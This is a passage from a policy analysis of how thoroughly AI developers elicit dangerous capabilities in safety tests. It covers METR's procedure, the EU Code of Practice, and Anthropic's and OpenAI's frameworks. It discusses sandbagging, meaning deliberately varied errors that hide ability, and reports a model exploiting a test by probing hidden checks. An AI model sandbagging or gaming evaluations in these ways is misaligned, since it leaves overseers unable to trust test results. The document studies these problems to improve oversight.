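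The Network's guide has two further limits as a minimum standard for dangerous capabilities. First, it covers automated tests of models but not agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests, but it refers testers to other documents, including METR's 2024 protocol, for the additional problems these tests raise. Second, the Network does not require testers to seek a model's upper bound. A developer could therefore follow the guide to measure ordinary performance, and the result would not support a rule-out claim. Any standard based on the guide would have to specify the level of capability that testers must try to reach.

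The Network leaves open which practices a tester with limited resources should prioritize, and whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice. A minimum standard would have to specify both.

### Capabilities that the procedure can miss

A team can follow all of METR's steps and still miss a capability. METR acknowledges that a limitation may be easy to remove but never show up as a specific failure that testers can correct. For example, an agent might work sensibly on a task and run out of ideas, leaving no obvious mistake in the transcript, when a different scaffold might have had it pursue ten ideas in parallel.

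The term "real failure" can also mislead, because METR uses it both for limits of the model and for cases where a better tool would help but would take a lot of work to find or build. Before the Naptime project built a better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo, a team reviewing the model's failures on memory flaws might reasonably have seen no obvious fix, made a good-faith attempt at one, and accepted the remaining failures as real. The team's score would have been far too low even though its records were in order.

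Sorting failures into spurious and real ones would probably miss sandbagging. METR expects spurious failures caused by a model's habits to recur and mostly to go in the same direction, so that an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot them. A model that deliberately made varied, technically plausible errors would not fit this description, so testers would probably class its errors as real. Fine-tuning might still bring out the hidden ability.

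### Who decides which failures are spurious

The testers decide which failures are real, and when they work for the developer, their employer benefits if they call a doubtful failure real. In the worked example, counting the 12 spurious failures as successes and the tradeoffs as failures gives 22 successes, a score of 44%. Moving three runs from "real" to "spurious" would raise the score to the 50% threshold, so two people who disagreed about only three of the 40 failures could disagree about the rule-out claim. METR asks testers to explain every failure so that outsiders can check the transcripts, but its criteria leave room for judgement. For example, it classifies a browser tool's failure to display a particular website as a tradeoff, even though this looks like a bug, because a fix for one site may not help with others.

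Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed. Steunebrink (2026) notes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits of widely used agent benchmarks have found frequent flaws, including brittle or incomplete programs for checking answers. If such a program rejects a correct solution, METR would call the failure spurious. Testers have to read a lot of transcripts to notice such failures. NIST warns that manual review can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and it suggests using AI tools to analyse transcripts. The International Network advises testers who do this to compare a sample of the results with human judgements.

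Evaluators also need to decide which successes count. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR found the model sometimes exploited the test, for instance by using intermediate submissions to reveal hidden checks. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the runs flagged for exploiting the test as failures, but rose beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable when it counted them as successes.

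Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task as intended. For a rule-out claim, it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would give better evidence. METR's guidelines allow this when there is a clear bug in the task, but otherwise restrict reruns of suspicious successes, since a developer could lower a score by declaring many of them spurious.

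Testers can limit their discretion by writing down the rules for sorting failures before they see results. The International Network considers such preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before testers receive the model. This would stop a team from choosing how to treat tradeoffs after learning which choice keeps the score below the threshold. But new models fail in ways nobody has listed, so some sorting would still depend on judgement.

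## The EU Code of Practice and its state-of-the-art standard

In the European Union, elicitation is part of how a developer can show that it complies with the law, whereas the testing procedures that METR, AISI and NIST publish are advice. The Code of Practice requires developers to work at the state of the art but does not prescribe a sequence of steps.

### Who the rules cover and who has signed

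Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and their risks could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must evaluate such models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code adds detail on elicitation, which the article does not mention.

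The Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

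The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

The chapter matters only to providers of systemic-risk models, so the number of signatories overstates its reach. Its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall into this group. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission changes the threshold, the chapter's standard, which was written for a few frontier companies, could apply to many companies with no frontier experience.

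### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving the testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. Nine independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, led the drafting of the chapter.

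The Code does not require any one of these techniques. Its glossary says that items following the word "including" are a required minimum, but the list in Appendix 3.2 begins with "such as". Skipping fine-tuning therefore does not by itself break the rule, but a signatory that does so would need to show that its other methods reach the state of the art.

In every case, signatories must at least match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and the context in which they expect people to use the model. Because of the words "at least", the first duty sets a minimum but no maximum, unlike the standard of matched attacker effort. A developer therefore cannot stop at the level of the assumed criminal group if better techniques exist than that group could apply.

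The duty to match expected use concerns scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products that the developer plans or is considering building around the model. It also includes existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. Suppose a company sells access to a new model mainly for customer service, while its rivals' customers run similar models as coding agents. If the company knows this and cannot rule out that its own customers will do the same, it has to test the model with an equivalent coding scaffold.

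This second duty matters most when a risk scenario has no attacker. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. A model may escape control without any human wanting it to, leaving the developer no misuse actor to match. The developer must still test the model with the tools it will have in ordinary use.

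Any standard based on the best current methods is weak if those methods are unreliable, as the rule on deception shows. OpenAI doubts that it can reliably catch covert sandbagging. If nobody else can either, a developer could use the best method available, comply with Appendix 3.2, and still report a score that the model had deliberately lowered.

The appendix applies to the full risk assessment that signatories complete before release and repeat when later events call for it. It does not apply to the lighter checks they run during development, such as automated tests at set amounts of training compute.

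### Best practice and the moving frontier

The glossary defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". This range is close to *C*, the attainable score in the rule-out formula. The definition does not specify who would attain these capabilities or with what resources.

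The glossary also ranks methods in three levels. The lowest is best practice, which consists of the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. The next is the state of the art, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The highest consists of methods that are more innovative still. Many duties in the Code require only "appropriate" measures, which can come from any level if they are suitable and necessary for the purpose, but signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art.

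A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak. Suppose every developer gives its models five attempts at each hacking task, and academic researchers then show that 100 attempts reveal much more capability. Five attempts might still be best practice, but 100 would be closer to the state of the art.

The Code does not explain how a company should identify state-of-the-art elicitation methods. A careful developer could first survey published methods and those its own staff use, including scaffolds its product teams have built. It would try the strongest candidates on the new model, because the best method for the previous model may not be the best for this one. It would then use the most effective combination and record the date of the survey. However they choose their methods, signatories must be able to justify the choice if asked by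 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

Even then, two reasonable people could disagree about the result. Suppose the capability threshold is 50% and a developer has four scores for the same model:

| Method | Score |
|---|---:|
| The safety team's usual scaffold | 34% |
| A scaffold published by a university | 41% |
| The company's own unreleased coding agent | 47% |
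| The same agent after fine-tuning on hacking exercises | 53% |

The developer should clearly use the university's scaffold if it has nothing better. The coding agent should also count as state of the art, since the forefront of technology need not be public and the company has access to the agent. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, and the rule-out claim depends on it. The appendix lists it as a possible technique, but if nobody has previously shown that this kind of training helps with these tasks, the developer could argue that fine-tuning went beyond the state of the art and that 47% is the score the Code requires.

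A rival's secret methods may be at the forefront, but a developer cannot copy what it does not know about, so a workable reading of the rule has to leave them out. A developer also cannot test every combination of the methods it does know. Ten techniques that testers can each switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, so in practice the "best" combination will be the best one that somebody has tried.

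### When a simpler method is enough

The Code's first recital, an introductory clause that guides interpretation, allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, explained that a developer did not need a more sophisticated test if a simple but rigorous one showed, without reasonable doubt, that a model's capabilities were too weak to create a given level of risk. The drafters wanted developers to avoid unnecessary work and concentrate on serious risks.

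The exception is sensible for a model like GPT-2 but risky for models near the frontier. A simple test cannot measure how far the score would rise with better elicitation, and even a very low score may not rule out a capability. If the threshold had been 50%, GPT-4 Turbo's original score of 5% on memory flaws would have been 45 points below it, but the model's results with the Naptime scaffold would still have proved the rule-out claim false.

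To use the exception safely, a developer needs evidence besides the score. The developer might show that the model fails much easier tasks on which any attack would depend, or that it is weaker in every relevant way than an older model whose capabilities testers have already elicited thoroughly. Under another recital, assessments should be proportionate to the risk, which supports lighter testing of weak models. Appendix 3.2 contains neither qualification, so a developer that relied on a simple test would be using the recitals to read "at least" less strictly.

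### How the drafters dropped the numbers

The elicitation rule went through four versions in eight months.

| Version | Required level | How to recognise it | Targets for elicitation work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Best-in-class | No definition | None |
| Second draft, December 2024 | State-of-the-art | Matches the best-known combination of techniques | 75% or 33% of the hours spent on the largest non-safety project |
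| Third draft, March 2025 | State-of-the-art, in proportion to the risk | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance | None |
| Final text, July 2025 | At least state-of-the-art | The forefront, beyond best practice | None |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) called for testers to "fully elicit" a model's capabilities. It did not specify what would show that an evaluation was thorough enough, and invited suggestions from readers.

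Under the second draft, a developer would reach the state of the art if it matched the best-known combination of techniques for its model or comparable ones, counting both its own internal methods and reproducible published methods. For the most severe risks, it would also have to roughly match the elicitation effort in its leading non-safety research. The drafters suggested a target of 75% of the engineering hours the developer spent on its largest non-safety project, and 33% for lower risks. If that project took 40,000 hours, the targets would be 30,000 and 13,200 hours.

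The comparison was reasonable because companies work hard to get the most out of a model they want to sell, so their commercial projects are a guide to what serious effort looks like. But the target depended on how a company divided its work among projects. If the same company had split its 40,000 hours equally among ten projects, the largest would have taken 4,000 hours and the higher target would have fallen to 3,000.

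The third draft removed the hours figure. Its drafters explained that the approach seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers, and that it "would not be sufficient either". They removed numerical indicators from several other measures because developers could game them. The draft also dropped the best-known-combination test from the elicitation rule, and instead defined the state of the art as what industry consensus reasonably recognised, or AI Office guidance confirmed, as the forefront. The Office could also list evaluation methods as insufficient, and a developer that used one would clearly fall short of the standard.

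The final text made the rule stricter but harder to apply. Agreement among providers now defines only best practice, and meeting best practice is no longer enough. The definition of the state of the art no longer mentions AI Office guidance or a list of insufficient methods. The final text also drops the aim of finding the "upper limit" of a model's current and foreseeable capabilities, and a remark that some attackers might not be able to elicit a model fully. The only number remaining near the elicitation rule is in a separate clause on resources, which gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period.

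The AI Office could still supply a test, because signatories agreed to interpret the chapter together with any guidance the Office issues on the Act. Its reported discussions with signatories in 2026 were about other subjects. The third meeting of their joint taskforce covered risk forecasting and harmful manipulation (CADE, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). The fourth covered monitoring after release and when a company may respond to a less careful competitor (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

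The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, shows what more detailed guidance might look like. It interprets the rules on who inside a company manages risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and their purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

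The two minimum duties in Appendix 3.2 would be redundant if the state of the art always covered everything an attacker or customer could do. The drafters presumably thought it might not, for instance because a customer had built a better scaffold than any researcher. A developer that used the best published methods but ignored that scaffold would then fail the expected-use duty.

### What eight developers disclosed

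In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, checked eight developers' disclosures, covering one model each, against the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Its table, *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, describes elicitation techniques for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

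Anthropic disclosed which elicitation techniques it used in particular tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In biology, for example, its testers allowed five attempts at long virology tasks, revised their prompts after studying failures, and used versions of the model that did not refuse. In a hacking test, the scaffold automatically summarised earlier work so the model could continue.

OpenAI reported 12 attempts at some hacking challenges for GPT-5. It also said it used special training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not specify which of these it used on which tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI used a given technique on the tests where it mattered.

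Google DeepMind gave some of the most precise figures. Its testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests. In tests of AI research, they compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so the comparison shows whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones.

The table measures what developers disclosed, which is weaker evidence of how well they tested their models than it may appear. A developer that published nothing may have tested its model thoroughly, and signatories give the AI Office more detail than they give the public. Meta and DeepSeek had released their models before the Code was final, and neither has signed it. A long list of techniques also doesn't establish that any of them was the best available. The Future of Life Institute could check whether a company had reported using a scaffold, but not whether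 a better scaffold would have raised the score by 20 points.

### Whether an open-ended standard can work

The main argument for the Code's approach is that it does not go out of date. A detailed rule written in 2023 might have told testers to prompt models to reason step by step, which many models now do without prompting. It would have missed the scaffolds that testers use today. Under the Code, a university team that publishes a better scaffold can raise the requirement for every signatory without an amendment to the text. The drafters recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027, after developers have released several more generations of models.

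An open-ended rule is also harder to satisfy through paperwork alone, because a company cannot easily claim to be at the forefront if outsiders can point to a better method. The Code treats new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently as advances in the state of the art, which gives developers some reason to look for them.

The main argument against the standard is that neither the developer nor the AI Office may know whether the developer has breached it. Suppose a developer reports a score of 34% in March, and in June an outside team gets 52% from the same model. If the team used a scaffold that appeared in May, the developer may have done everything the Code required. If the scaffold had been public since January, the developer probably fell short, unless it had a good reason to think the scaffold would not help. The gap alone therefore does not show a breach, and the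 Code gives no cut-off date after which a developer may ignore new methods.

Someone also has to follow the frontier closely enough to judge such cases. When the drafters published the final text, they wrote that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office and recommended a special unit for it. They also wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers know far more about current methods than a team of that size can, so the Office may have to rely on the companies it supervises to learn what the state of the art is.

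The AI Office has mainly used technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. These private talks could produce a practical understanding of what counts as adequate elicitation sooner than formal guidance would. But if the results stay confidential, outside researchers cannot check whether the Office has accepted inadequate elicitation.

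The standard is still precise enough to identify gross neglect. A developer that gave a model one attempt at each task, without tools, and counted refusals as inability would fall below any plausible state of the art. It is harder to judge a developer that uses several good methods but omits a better one.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office judges compliance against definitions that providers partly set. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For elicitation, it could record which methods a developer considered, which it rejected and why it stopped testing. The Office could then spot a provider that stopped well before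 the others. Such a provider would probably be below best practice, and therefore below the state of the art, even if nobody could say exactly where the frontier was.

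## What AI developers' own safety frameworks promise

Several developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks. Five of the eight developers covered by Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

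Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and its change log gives reasons for many of the revisions. Over that time, the company replaced numerical elicitation requirements with a general promise of effort.

### Anthropic's original numbers

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included elicitation in its definition of a dangerous model. A model reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. This applied even if the model needed further work to do so, as long as that work cost less than 1% as much as training it. The work would use the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts. Testing the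 model without them would therefore not have been enough to place it below ASL-3.

The 1% figure tied the requirement to the model's training cost. If training cost $100 million, testers had to consider what someone could do with up to $1 million, roughly the budget of the criminal group that the Code assumes. If it cost $1 billion, the figure rose to $10 million, the budget RAND assumes for a leading state-sponsored group. The rule was a poor proxy for what attackers could spend, because their budgets don't depend on how much a developer spends on training.

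Anthropic also set a safety margin in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It would test again after every fourfold increase, as well as every three months.

The sixfold margin left little room for under-elicitation because it also had to cover further training between tests. If testers miss a technique worth a fivefold increase in compute, the low end of AISI's range for elicitation, a model that scores just below the warning level is really at about five times that level, which is still inside the margin. If training then adds a fourfold increase before the next test, the model reaches about 20 times the warning level, far beyond the danger point at six times. This comparison is rough because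 the two measures of compute are not identical.

In Version 1.0, Anthropic also committed to stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it discovered after release that the model had been under-elicited and could reach the warning level.

### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. Some tests had lacked basic, well-known elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer, although version 1.0 had called for "close to our best" techniques. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had started to track such gaps.

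Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict a margin with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, after its teams took extra time to improve their elicitation.

Anthropic removed the 1% figure and the sixfold margin in version 2.0, published that month. It explained that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. It also lengthened the re-test interval to six months, because the three-month rule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

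A standard based on what realistic attackers could do replaced the numbers. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Because an attacker might steal the model or get around its refusals, testers had to use versions of the model without the safety training that could hide a capability. They also had to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused less. Anthropic would consider what scaffolds and expert prompts could add, and would informally forecast how much scores might rise before the next round of tests.

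If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

This revision was looser in some ways and stricter in others. It no longer set a budget or a fixed margin for testers, and it did not specify the team size or funding of "realistic attackers". But version 2.2 required specific steps to stop refusals from lowering scores, whereas the original policy had asked only for "proper effort". An outsider with access to the test records could have checked whether Anthropic had taken those steps.

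### "Significant effort"

Anthropic dropped the rule about realistic attackers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are risky, for example through capability tests, and to share what it finds. This promise fits none of the five kinds of standard. The word "elicitation" appears only in the change log, in descriptions of older rules. Anthropic no longer commits in this policy to particular techniques, to matching an attacker during tests, or to a safety margin.

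Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, none of them specific to elicitation. A company acting alone may be unable to meet the strictest safety requirements, the political climate had turned against regulation, and Anthropic's thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

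Better elicitation would not have helped much with that problem. If a company already assumes that its model can help a novice build a weapon, and protects the model accordingly, a higher score changes nothing. Elicitation still matters for thresholds that Anthropic says its models have not reached, such as CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. In February 2026, Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but conceded that such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

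Version 3.4 requires more outside scrutiny than earlier versions. Anthropic shares its regular Risk Reports, unredacted, with at least 200 employees. Outside experts must review a report if it is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. These reviewers must know how tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic.

However, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If weak elicitation leads Anthropic to wrongly place a model below that threshold, the mandatory review does not happen. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can still request one. About once a year, a separate outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

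Besides this policy, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting SB 53 (California's frontier AI law) and other legal requirements. By signing the Code, it also agreed to state-of-the-art elicitation. A weaker voluntary policy does not lower that requirement, but readers can no longer learn from Anthropic's best-known safety document how hard the company will try to elicit a model's capabilities.

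### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI also has a voluntary framework and a legal one. The voluntary one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that OpenAI tests models to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" and designs its elicitation to detect whether a model reaches the company's danger thresholds. These aims require different amounts of work. Testers can stop once a model reaches a threshold, but if it stays below, they need to get close to the full extent of its abilities before they can rule the threshold out.

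OpenAI revised this framework in April 2025 partly because it was releasing models more often. It planned to rely on "scalable" tests that could keep up with frequent releases, and to validate them with periodic deeper investigations. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the deeper investigations would happen less often and that the framework does not give details of the tests. This approach saves effort, but a scaffold validated on one model may work poorly on the next. For any model released between deeper investigations, OpenAI would be assuming that the old methods still work.

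The framework also covers sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. For open refusals, OpenAI can calculate this bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer, as it did in Astra's biology tests. Covert sandbagging is much harder to bound. If testers cannot tell which wrong answers are deliberate, the only completely safe bound counts them all as correct, which gives every model a perfect score.

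OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's law. The company promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't specify the size of a margin. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. The promise of state-of-the-art evaluations differs slightly from the Code's requirement, which is about elicitation, because a company could run an excellent test with a mediocre scaffold.

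OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It did this with Astra in August 2026. This approach protects against under-elicitation only when testers doubt their result. If a bad scaffold produces a low score and nobody suspects the scaffold, the company will believe it has ruled the capability out.

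When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasoning and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It could list a major improvement in public scaffolds as one of these conditions, which would give it a reason to re-test. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

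### How the promises compare

The table covers Anthropic's three main versions and OpenAI's legal framework. "None" means the document sets no elicitation requirement of that kind, although the company may still do the work.

| | Anthropic 1.0, 2023 | Anthropic 2.2, 2025 | Anthropic 3.4, 2026 | OpenAI, legal framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of standard | State of the art, with an input figure | Attacker-relative, with some required steps | None of the five | State of the art |
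| Techniques | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompts | Basic fine-tuning required; scaffolds and expert prompts considered | None | None |
| Attacker | Someone who steals the model | Realistic attackers | None | None |
| Budget | Up to 1% of training cost | None | None | None |
| Safety margin | Sixfold in effective compute | Informal forecasts | None | "Appropriate" |
| Re-test | Every three months or fourfold increase in effective compute | After six months of new techniques or a fourfold increase | Risk Report every three to six months | Possible throughout the model's life |
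| Who decides | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

Microsoft's framework, like version 2.2 of Anthropic's, ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers but does not specify those resources.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. In its summary page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company promises to look for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life and to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". These promises cover when to test and whom to involve, but don't specify how hard to try to elicit capabilities. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update's stronger security standard but calls its new governance section thin.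 It finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### What companies disclose about particular models

A framework describes what a company intends to do, and readers can look for what the company did in the system card, a report released with a model. To interpret a score, they need to know which version of the model was tested and what scaffold, token limit and number of attempts it had.

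The number of attempts alone can transform a result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once is:

1 − 0.8^*k*

where *k* is the number of attempts. With five attempts, the chance is 67%, and with 12 it is 93%. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model. The 2025 comparison in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found some disclosure of this kind, including Anthropic's use of flexible token limits in hacking tests.

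A company's classification of a model also affects how much its tests have to prove. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in hacking and biology, so the company doesn't need low scores to show that they are below High in those areas. The card also claims that all three fall below High in AI self-improvement, which could be wrong if testing under-elicited the models. Readers checking a system card should therefore start with the thresholds that the developer says its model has not reached.

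Developers now admit that their results may be too low, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology scores. But readers can't tell from such admissions whether another week of work would add two points to a score or 30. Developers could give readers a better idea by reporting the score after each round of elicitation. If a model's score went from 20% to 30%, 34% and then 35%, more work of the same kind would probably add little. If it went from 20% to 28%, 36% and then 44%, the testers stopped too early.

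### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy. METR based it mainly on the Code, and the November 2025 revision also draws on California's law. METR marks which clauses come from each source and which it added. It doesn't consider the template state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable, and says it would not necessarily recommend the same rules if the law did not require them. The template is therefore best read as an example of how a company could turn the Code's duties into its own commitments.

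A company that adopted it would promise state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. It would run lighter tests every time effective compute doubled, after each phase of post-training (the work that turns a newly trained model into a usable product), and before giving the model new tools or using it for important internal work. The company would run a full assessment before release and whenever the model's abilities, configuration or access to tools changed materially. Outside evaluators would get the most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, and could read the model's written reasoning.

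Anthropic's old six-month rule used calendar time because the company had no way to measure how much elicitation techniques had improved. Under a calendar rule alone, a company could give its model a web browser in the second month and not test the combination until the sixth. METR's template avoids this by requiring a test before the model receives new tools. Because the company may not notice tools built by outsiders, the template also includes monitoring of what the model can do after release.

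METR also puts elicitation into a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2023. In the August 2025 version of METR's template, one example of a dangerous level is an "elicited" model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company that tested a model in a poor scaffold could not use the low score to declare the model below this level, because the threshold applies to what the model can do after proper elicitation. The company would still need a standard for what "elicited" means, and the template uses the Code's standard.

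### How much discretion developers should have

Anthropic's experience supports giving developers discretion over methods. Its three-month deadline led to rushed work, and it could not show that its models met the sixfold margin. Developers also know things that someone writing a general rule does not, such as which refusals their training tends to produce and what their unreleased agents can do.

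The same experience shows the risk of letting developers decide how much effort is enough. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for near-best elicitation, but the company still left out basic techniques. Because the policy set a definite standard, the omission was a clear shortfall, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. A team that made the same omission today could still say that it had put in significant effort.

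The people who judge the elicitation effort also have a stake in the result. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision, and their companies earn money from releasing models. Under-elicitation can happen without bad faith, because a team that expects a low score has little reason to question one, while a high score that could delay a release will get close scrutiny.

This pressure probably grows when crossing a threshold requires more demanding protections. Anthropic said it could put its ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost, so it could treat a borderline model as if it had crossed the threshold. It also warned that one company might find it impossible to achieve the protections for higher levels alone. A company in that position has much more to lose from a high score, so its own judgement that it tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities is weaker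 evidence that it did.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is a reasonable compromise between a fixed formula and full discretion. Testers could choose their methods, but they had to fine-tune the model and test versions whose safety training did not hide capabilities. The company also had to treat the model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. The framework's main omission was a description of the "realistic attackers" precise enough for an outsider to check.

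## Minimum testing days

A minimum number of testing days prevents a developer from deciding for itself that three days were enough. It is the simplest kind of fixed minimum because anyone who knows two dates can check it. The Code gives a figure for testing before release. Proposals from November 2026 would also make developers wait before their own staff can use a new model in their work.

### Twenty business days in the Code

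Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

The 20-day figure is only an example, so a signatory that allows 12 days has not automatically broken the rule, but it would have to explain why 12 days suited its tests. Twenty days may also be too few for a new method, such as a trial in which beginners work with the model for several weeks.

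The period covers design as well as testing, so part of it can pass before the new model exists. Suppose a team spends eight days designing a hacking test, three debugging it on an older model, six running it on the new model and three analysing the results. That makes 20 days, but the team tests the new model for only six of them. The appendix does not specify whether this is enough, or whether different risks can share one period. A team that covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks in the same 20 days has an average of five days for each.

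Other duties in the appendix reduce this problem. Signatories must provide adequate staff, compute for long runs and re-runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. They must also give independent outside evaluators adequate time and resources on the same terms. None of these duties has a number, so the 20 days are the easiest part to check, which makes them easy to mistake for the whole requirement.

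### A wait before internal use

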